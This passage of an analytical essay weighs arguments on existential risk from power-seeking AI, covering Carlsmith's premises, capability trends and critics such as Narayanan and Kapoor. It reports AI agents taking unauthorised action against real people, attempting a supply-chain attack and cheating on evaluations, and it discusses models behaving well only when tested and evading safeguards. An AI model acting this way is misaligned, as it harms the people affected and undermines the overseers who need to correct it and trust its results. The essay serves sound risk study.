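The product of the superforecasters' probabilities is twice Carlsmith's after three premises, but about one twenty-fifth of his after the last. They were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful planning systems would be feasible and hard to align, but much less confident that the systems would take control from humanity.

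When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Multiplying medians need not give the same figure as asking directly, but critics also suspect a bias in the method, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 53% from six premises, or 28% from twelve. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six by then. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

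Carlsmith's total ranges from about 1% to 40% when he uses his lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be 4%. Their close agreement is weak evidence for either estimate when the inputs are this uncertain. Splitting the risk into premises is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk.

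### Capability measured by results

The first premise requires systems to outperform people, whatever goes on inside them. Carlsmith's definition of planning places no particular constraint on the algorithm. The system only has to do something close enough to choosing actions with a model of the world that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, while a thermostat does not. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself qualify a chatbot, since it may not have chosen the plan to advance any objective. To count as understanding its situation, a system must be able to work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if someone tried to switch it off, and use the answer in its plans.

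The best-known definitions of machine intelligence in this field are also about results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. For the computer scientist Stuart Russell, machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a formula for it:

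Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight.

Bostrom's definition compares a machine with people and requires breadth. Russell's could apply to a program that only plays chess. Legg and Hutter's requires breadth without mentioning people, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. None of these definitions depends on the machine's internal process. In Legg and Hutter's formula, π specifies only which action the agent takes after each possible history, so two agents that always act alike get the same score even if one is a lookup table like Block's.

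Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose group of abilities such as planning, learning and deducing, but little in his argument depends on the word. AI companies also define dangerous capability by the results a model can achieve. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

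### Evidence about feasibility

A common objection to the first premise is that such systems are a long way off. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) argues that progress had slowed, that exponential growth cannot continue forever, and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It also cites Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments. The mathematical results of 2026 have made its account of a slowdown out of date. Exponential growth must indeed end, but we cannot infer from this when it will.

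The most widely used measure of this growth comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time t that a human expert needs:

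P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if H is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person half an hour, but 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long it can work unattended.

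In its original 2025 analysis, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The trend is good evidence that models can do increasingly long software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the first premise, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and have less definite standards of success, and agents do substantially worse when a person grades their work as a whole. The tasks also don't test persuasion or political strategy, which are on Carlsmith's list.

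The measure is also running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Tests in simulated networks measure one dangerous skill more directly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), later reported that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

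The December result shows that AI systems can do difficult work in at least one field that brings power. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. The test therefore doesn't show how much a member of the public could do with these models, and it shows even less about whether a model would attack anyone on its own initiative.

Forecasters have to extend such results to systems that don't exist, and small differences in the assumed growth rate soon produce large differences in the forecast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold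 one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

*Think Fast*, a study of how well models do tasks without a chain of thought, also underestimated progress. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the 50% time horizon for such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, although the estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

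These errors are a reason not to assume that progress will be slow, but they don't justify trusting faster extrapolations, since a trend may speed up or slow down. Trends in task length also don't cover the later premises, because nobody has a series of measurements running from breaking into test networks to taking control of the world.

### Incentives to build systems that plan

The main objection to the second premise is that companies may get what they want from specialised tools. Carlsmith imagines a business that replaces its chief executive with several programs, none of which pursues the company's earnings. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical.

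He replies that a combination of programs that selects and carries out plans to raise earnings still counts as a planning system, whatever each program does separately. People could approve each step, but that would slow the system down, and competitors might skip human approval.

Carlsmith nevertheless gives a 20% chance that planning and an understanding of the wider situation will not be very useful. He notes that predictions of the form "people need this ability for the task, so machines will too" have a poor record. In 2021 he thought that existing systems lacked at least one of the two properties. The spread of AI agents since then is good evidence of demand for planning, but not of demand for systems with all the properties in his first premise.

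### Why capable systems might have bad aims

Another objection is that an AI model does only what people tell it to do. The Brookings commentary raises this objection and answers it with the example of an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. They wanted it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only when the fault lies in the system's objectives. An employee who gives a bad presentation is incompetent, but one who steals from the company has the wrong aim and may pursue it very competently. Greater ability helps with incompetence but can make misaligned behaviour worse.

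Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This means that a sufficiently intelligent system would not have to see which aims are good, though some people hope it would. If someone built a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and there is no reason to expect its goal to change to winning.

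The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and particular goals might still go together in practice. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, say that the classic arguments for AI risk usually rely on a stronger version, which treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. This version is a claim about how developers make AI systems, and it needs separate evidence.

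### Why they might seek power

A second idea, instrumental convergence, is that many of the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged, and gains resources and abilities. In one of OpenAI's experiments, two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both learned to control the objects. The hiders locked away ramps that the seekers could have used to reach them.

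A system needs more than bad aims to threaten humanity. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. This could do serious harm, but engineers can correct the system. It would begin to endanger humanity if it resisted correction or broke into other computers to pursue its aim.

Critics reply that people have goals too, and most of them don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that for most people the attempt would take too much effort and probably fail. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. A system that could gain power as easily as picking up that cheque might behave very differently from one with ordinary human abilities.

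Power would be useful to a planner whatever its origins. This answers those who attribute the human desire for power to evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. A stronger version of their objection is that developers can train against power-seeking, whereas evolution involved no attempt to prevent it. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and it is part of why he gives the third premise a probability of only 40%. But he worries that a system trained this way would have to understand that power would help it and still consistently ignore plans to get it.

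Salib and Goldstein also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who in 2024 found gaps in Bostrom's reasoning. Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default outcome. This conclusion is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that power-seeking be likely enough to matter.

### Do models trained on human text fit the theory?

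Bostrom and others developed these ideas before language models existed. Salib and Goldstein argue that a model that learns by imitating human text will probably pick up roughly human goals rather than random ones. Language models have also become much better at reasoning without showing any sign of pursuing one goal at all costs. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model consuming the world to make sure it has counted its paperclips correctly, as in a version of Bostrom's thought experiment.

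They don't conclude that AI is safe. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models rewards correct answers rather than imitation. Similar training produced AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose strategies people often found strange, so this kind of training may weaken whatever human-like goals a model got from imitation. Human-like goals could be dangerous too, because people with ordinary goals fight wars over scarce resources.

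Some real cases relevant to the argument appeared in 2026. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why a model called Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or services that the intended target relies on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised activity of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

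These cases refute the claim that AI models do only what people tell them to do, and they show that learning from human text doesn't prevent serious misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. Agents taking a test of hacking skills are already looking for ways to attack, so they may have carried an assigned task too far rather than sought power for later use. People also cheat on tests, so imitation could explain the cheating as well as optimisation could. A system that sought lasting power would need aims that last beyond a single task, and none of these findings establishes that the systems had such aims.

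Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a series of narrower claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while people were testing it and badly at other times. In a closed test environment at AISI, an agent called OpenClaw worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite measures to prevent this. Doing so takes some of the skills needed to know when to hide bad behaviour, though it is not the same ability.

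### From damage to permanent loss of power

The fourth premise holds only if people deploy dangerous systems despite strong reasons not to. Companies lose money when their products cause disasters, and Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning before the large ones. He still gives the premise a 65% probability, because many companies and governments will be able to deploy such systems and only a few need to be reckless. The others may then feel pressure to follow.

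A trillion dollars of damage is far from the end of human control. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Societies also respond to disasters. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans even though the technology seems to be within reach. A major AI failure might similarly lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban.

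Carlsmith accepts all this, which is why he gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40%. But he thinks correction could still fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from earlier failures. Safe systems might cost more or do less than unsafe ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And unlike a damaged reactor, a system that seeks power can work against attempts to stop it, or behave well for years until it has a good chance of resisting successfully.

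The superforecasters gave this premise a 5% probability. This is their largest disagreement with Carlsmith, and it alone makes their product eight times smaller than his. Tests of today's models can do little to resolve the disagreement, because the answer depends as much on how governments and companies would respond as on the systems. Carlsmith's figures also leave out catastrophes that don't come from an AI's own pursuit of power, such as one in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

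Some critics dispute even the sixth premise, arguing that the future might still be good if the systems that took over were conscious and flourishing, or shared some human values. Carlsmith replies that intelligence does not guarantee good values, and that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI systems, which is different from having it taken from them. The superforecasters gave the premise 40%, but Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to them because he considers it more a question of ethics than of forecasting. The premise also affects the product of their probabilities less than the fifth does. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise that product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

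## Whether an answer to one question settles the other

Carlsmith's premises are about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will aim at and whether people will stop them. None mentions reasoning. Some writers nevertheless argue directly from the claim that language models do not reason to the conclusion that AI does not threaten humanity. In the reverse argument, evidence that models reason is taken as evidence that catastrophe is near. Both arguments depend on further premises that are easy to overlook.

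### From "models do not reason" to "no threat"

The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) makes the first argument when it reports that LLMs do not master new tasks without explicit instruction, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". The researchers, led by Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, tested models on tasks they had not been explicitly trained to do. They concluded that the models' apparent reasoning came from memory, command of language and in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following a few examples in the prompt.

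Co-author Tayyar Madabushi repeated the conclusion in a post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), arguing that models that depend on examples and clear instructions lack autonomy. He allows that a completely different technology might be dangerous one day. Gurevych was more cautious, saying the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) is blunter: "Guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world."

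Suppose that current models do not reason. To conclude that near-future AI is no existential threat, one has to add four premises:

1. The weakness comes from the architecture, so different training would not remove it.
2. It will last for the whole period of the forecast.
3. It also limits systems that combine a model with tools.
4. An existential threat requires the ability that the models lack.

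An article in Communications of the ACM supports the claim about architecture. It attributes several faults of LLMs to the design of deep neural networks and their training procedures, and argues that these faults do not depend on scale. But developers can change the training without changing the design. Bai and colleagues' small network failed at multiplication after one kind of training and mastered it after another. A model's failure therefore does not by itself show that its architecture is at fault.

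Predictions that a weakness will last have a poor record. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) that LLMs could not do physics, but the writer Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) cited their answers to quantum physics problems as a sign that AI was in one sense already "smart" enough for most office jobs. Some weaknesses may still last, and the reversal curse has survived in a milder form. But developers could replace the transformer before the forecast's end date.

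Smith's 2023 post also illustrates the mistake about tools. He listed six ways humanity might die out, including nuclear war and extermination by robots, and argued that an LLM could cause none of them because it could only talk. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he explains that he had overlooked that computer code is also a language. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes how an agent turns text into action in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026). An ordinary program sends the model a goal, a description of the current situation and a request for the next step. The program carries out the reply, updates the description and starts again. The model still only produces text, but the system can delete files or attack a server.

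The remaining premise, that a threat requires reasoning, has two counterexamples. A chess engine beats every human player by examining enormous numbers of positions, whether or not anything in it resembles human thought. A virus can kill millions of people without representing, inferring or planning anything. TechTalks finds it ludicrous to rank a next-word predictor with pandemics and nuclear war. There may be good reasons to rank it lower, but an absence of reasoning cannot be one, since viruses and warheads don't reason either. TechTalks gives a better reason when it says that people know how pandemics and nuclear weapons kill, whereas the ways AI might do so are speculative.

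The premise holds for some senses of "reasoning" and some kinds of threat. A system that could not plan well or handle unfamiliar situations would be unlikely to take power from people who can. If the other three premises were also true, the power-seeking catastrophe that Carlsmith describes would be very unlikely during the period in question. But a system could fail Boghossian's test for inference, because nobody holds it responsible for its conclusions, and still be dangerous because it outperforms people at strategy and hacking.

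### From "models reason" to "the threat is near"

Suppose instead that models reason in every sense researchers can test. Catastrophe would still require that they be very capable in fields that bring power, that some have misaligned goals, that they have access to the means to do harm, and that safeguards fail.

The ability to reason does not give a system its goals. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture would count as an exceptional reasoner on the functional account, but its success is no evidence that it had any goal beyond the proof.

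Access is also a separate matter. A brilliant strategist locked in a cell, whose notes nobody reads, can work out how to overthrow the government but cannot act on her plan. If the guards begin to read her notes and take her advice, she gains some power, so access is a matter of degree. An AI model that millions of people consult already has some access, but this comes from how people use it, and an equally good model on an isolated computer would not have it.

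Safeguards also sometimes work. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. This is evidence that people can use capable agents widely without disaster when the agents have ordinary tasks and restrictions. It is much weaker evidence about more capable systems, or about agents in less restricted settings, such as the agents AISI found taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

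People who give a high probability of catastrophe usually rely on more than the models' ability to reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone who thought such a plan existed could agree with him about the models' abilities and still give a much lower probability.

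The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. If this happened, people would have less time to detect bad aims and build defences, and the other conditions for catastrophe would become more likely, though not certain.

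### Catastrophe without a reasoning agent

The catastrophe that Carlsmith analyses involves an AI system that makes plans and seeks power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from accidents and from misuse by malicious people. It gives the example of a 2022 experiment showing that an AI system designed to find new medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The program had no aims of its own, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals it listed.

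In such cases people can do the planning. A government agency or a terrorist group can choose the objective, divide it into steps and decide when to act and when to hide, while the AI does the parts it can do better than any person. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, combined human strategy with automatic execution in this way. If a small group used far more powerful AI to take permanent control of everyone else, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what the group wanted.

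People and the AI they misuse can together form a system that plans, even if only the people do the planning. Who does the planning affects how others can defend themselves. One person can direct only so many AI systems at once, and a conspiracy leaves messages and purchases that investigators can trace. But misuse requires less capability from the AI, so it could become dangerous sooner.

Smith's greatest fear is now of this kind. He imagines a terrorist who gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to design deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories that could produce them. Smith is not a biologist and does not know whether this is possible. According to the answer he got from GPT-5.2, AI does not yet remove the need for laboratory tests of new viruses, and this route is less likely to lead to human extinction than to the collapse of civilisation. The scenario requires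 a model that can solve unfamiliar problems in biology and hacking, though not one with aims. Evidence that models fail outside familiar cases would therefore be a reason to think this scenario less likely too.

Smith also worries about dependence on AI. As AI writes more of the software for farm machinery, fewer people may know how to repair it, and a widespread failure could lead to famine. Such a failure could happen without any person or AI intending it. Smith cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. Lower quiz scores are only weak evidence for a risk of famine, and Smith thinks there is a good chance that people could get another company's AI to fix the software.

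People might also lose control slowly, through decisions that each seem reasonable. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers and taxpayers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick makes a related argument about politics. He fears that AI working as intended will strengthen existing trends, especially the concentration of capital, until something else permanently replaces liberal democracy.

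The most doubtful step here is from losing influence to losing it permanently, since people have recovered democracy before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they might fail this time, because strikes and tax revolts work only if somebody needs the strikers' labour or the rebels' money. This kind of catastrophe requires AI that is good and cheap enough to replace most people, but whether it "really" reasons makes no difference to an employer who can buy the same results for less.

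A system can be dangerous without matching people at everything. Future systems might keep the uneven abilities of today's language models, becoming extremely strong in some fields while remaining far below people in others. GPT-6.2 Astra already shows a version of this pattern. It broke into AISI's hardest simulated network but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary research work. Asking when AI will reach human-level intelligence draws attention away from which abilities will arrive first and what people could do with them.

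### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for low risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They do not deny that AI reasons, and they accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A loss of control requires AI systems to gain capability and then power. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that power will follow from capability, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

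Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI tools, not with unaided people. A chess player with an engine can hardly improve on the engine's moves, because chess rewards fast calculation. They think few important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not substantially outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, people with AI assistance will be able to supervise most AI systems.

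Supervision does not have to mean that a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this as a general solution because the person would either approve everything automatically or lose business to a faster competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security:

- audits before and during use, and monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour changes;
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit;
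- access only to the data and tools that a task requires;
- actions that people can reverse.

They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. In response to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, they argue that a robot that broke traffic laws or stole when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never get control of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that overseers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. On competition, they point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, overtook less cautious rivals such as Cruise, which lost its licence.

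The argument hardly depends on whether models reason. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor should a new breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it. They expect AI's effects to be slow because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, which people could accept whether or not they think models reason.

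Their weakest claim is that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while companies develop it. AISI caught agents taking unauthorised action during an evaluation, which is supposed to come before deployment. Testing on minor tasks also gives less protection if a system can tell a test from real use. And the essay explicitly excludes military AI, where secrecy and fear of an enemy might weaken the incentives the argument relies on.

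Critics have attacked other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. *AI is not normal technology* treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and describes some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The AI Futures Project objects that self-improving AI would overcome the supposed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world data. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

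The two camps also agree, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should give current AI control of critical systems. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply, and agree that its arrival within ten years would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely that arrival is and how well outside controls would hold.

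### Newport's argument

Newport reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that making LLMs larger will not be nearly enough, and that the hope that models will design their own successors is an old idea without technical details. He also calls the abilities of LLMs uneven and limited. This part of his case does depend on what the models lack, so it needs evidence that they will continue to lack it. In his essays, he asserts this more than he shows it.

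The other part of Newport's argument would stand even if he were wrong about that. He says the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, a model with its safety restrictions removed, few checks on their actions, and permission to run for days without supervision. He blames this combination for the hacking attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which came from OpenAI's experiments. A model with these features might not need to reason well to do considerable damage, and the ability to reason might not make a model dangerous without them. He expects computer crime and disruption rather than extinction, and thinks companies could stop building such agents with almost no loss of expected revenue.

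That last claim is hard to believe. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks alone, and Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from every process that can run without them. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI gave up such agents, others could build them. Newport's list is still useful because companies and governments can restrict the features on it without first settling whether the model reasons.

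In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), Newport adds the moral argument that companies should stop if they believe their products might destroy humanity, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening people for profit. This may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it is not evidence about the risk, because a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

Arguments that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have the same limitation. They concern what people should pay attention to, not how likely a catastrophe is, and such talk could be distracting whether the risk is large or small. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence of this distraction, and suggest that ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of extinction does.

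### What does connect the two questions

Some findings about reasoning do bear on existential risk, most clearly those about long tasks. A system that wanted to take power, or that someone was using to do so, would have to carry out thousands of steps without a fatal mistake, and notice and repair smaller ones. How soon models can do this reliably affects how soon such a takeover becomes possible.

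Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects it to take this long because he thinks AI still has faults, including confusion, made-up facts, and a weak grasp of its situation and of how to pursue goals. In the Asterisk statement, both camps said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They pointed out that a system can do well on average and still make worse mistakes than any person would.

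Measurements of long tasks are imprecise enough that people can still disagree widely about dates. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, as *AI #157* reports, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. At the seven-month doubling time METR originally found, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than two years.

Failures on unfamiliar problems can also raise or lower the risk. A model that applies a method only to problems like those in its training is less useful to both scientists and terrorists. It would also be worse at carrying out its own plan against people who respond unexpectedly.

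However, the same weakness can affect what the model has learned about safety. A model might refuse a dangerous request in familiar words but comply when someone disguises it, much as GPT-4 failed at block-stacking problems with disguised names. An agent might respect a restriction in situations its training covered and ignore it elsewhere. Better reasoning could help a model recognize that the restriction still applies, but it could also help a model with bad aims find a way around the restriction.

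Some safety failures come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who uses a model to write persuasive emails for a fraud. Collecting public information and writing an email are each harmless on their own, and the model may receive no information about how the person will combine them. Better reasoning can't supply that information, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences such as email filters and secure browsers.

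### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much an answer about reasoning might change a forecast. Let a be the probability that highly capable AI systems arrive by a certain date. Let c be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if they do, and d the probability if they do not, for instance through misuse of weaker systems. The total probability is

P = a × c + (1 − a) × d

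Suppose a is 0.4, c is 0.1 and d is 0.005. These numbers are invented for the example. The total is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.043, or 4.3%.

Suppose new experiments convince someone that language models have a lasting weakness in reasoning, so this person halves the probability of arrival to 0.2. The table shows the effect of this change and some others.

| Change | a | c | d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
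| None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 4.3% |
| Arrival half as likely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.4% |
| Arrival impossible | 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Arrival certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10% |
| Better safeguards halve c | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.3% |

Halving the probability that capable systems arrive lowers the risk to 2.4%, which is still far from zero. Better safeguards that halved c would lower it about as much, even if everyone agreed that the models reasoned perfectly. If capable systems were certain to arrive, the risk would rise only to 10%, because it would still be uncertain what they would aim at and whether people could control them.

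The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be without such systems. If d were 0.03 instead of 0.005, the total would start at 5.8%, and halving the probability of arrival would lower it only to 4.4%. Someone who mainly fears what people will do with weaker AI therefore has less reason to be reassured by evidence that language models cannot reason.

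## Why researchers on the two questions reach different conclusions

An answer about reasoning settles little about risk, so people can hold any of the four combinations of answers without contradicting themselves. The table gives a view that fits each combination and names only people whose own statements since 2025 answer both questions.

| | Serious near-term threat | No serious near-term threat |
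|---|---|---|
| Current models reason | They will soon outperform people at strategy and hacking, and nobody knows how to control them. | They work things out well, but people can limit their access and correct their mistakes. |
| Current models do not reason | They can still help people make weapons or break into computers. | They fail outside familiar cases and are not seeking power. (Gary Marcus, Tayyar Madabushi) |

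Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a commentary on Apple's puzzle experiments, he argues that these networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. He concludes that LLMs are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus does not think machines are trying to take over or are superintelligent yet, though he expects superintelligence eventually.

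Other researchers are harder to classify. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, but this description implies nothing about extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He could hold that view regardless of how he thinks the models work.

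*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes an estimate of 0% to Yann LeCun and about 50% to Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks. It took the figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and readers cannot tell from them what either man thinks about reasoning. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture, quoted by Fortune (2026), that a language system works better if people build no linguistic knowledge into it, because it acquires plenty by itself. But knowledge of language is not the same as reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, has argued that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. His argument, like the estimates, concerns only the question of risk.

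### Manheim's two views

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks disputes about existential risk often depend on whether LLMs are "doing reasoning". He describes two views, using names he admits are unfair.

On the "stochastic parrot" view, a model has only a confused picture of the world, drawn from patterns in text. It does well in exams largely because its training data included the questions, or others like them, so the credit belongs to the people who wrote the answers. When someone changes a question slightly, the model fails because it never understood the original.

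On the "already AGI" view, the training text is rich enough for a model to form a largely coherent picture of the world. The model passes exams much as most students do, by combining familiar patterns with some understanding. It fails on altered questions because it gives the usual answer without paying attention, as people also do. Telling it to think step by step makes it more careful, so those mistakes came from sloppiness rather than inability.

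Each view explains some of the evidence. Models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to get its altered version wrong, as the first view predicts. But irrelevant details also sway people, as the second view predicts, and leaked answers cannot explain a proof that nobody had written before.

Manheim suspects that the question of whether models reason is partly a question about whether people do. If people rarely reason in the strict sense, a machine may not need to reason that way to match them, though it might need to in order to surpass them. He quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias, who said that most optimists about AI are really sceptics about superintelligence. Someone could therefore concede that LLMs reason as well as most people and still think nothing far more capable is coming soon.

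If Manheim is right, beliefs about what LLMs can become should correlate with beliefs about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, collected data that allow a rough test. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors of conference papers. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

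| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
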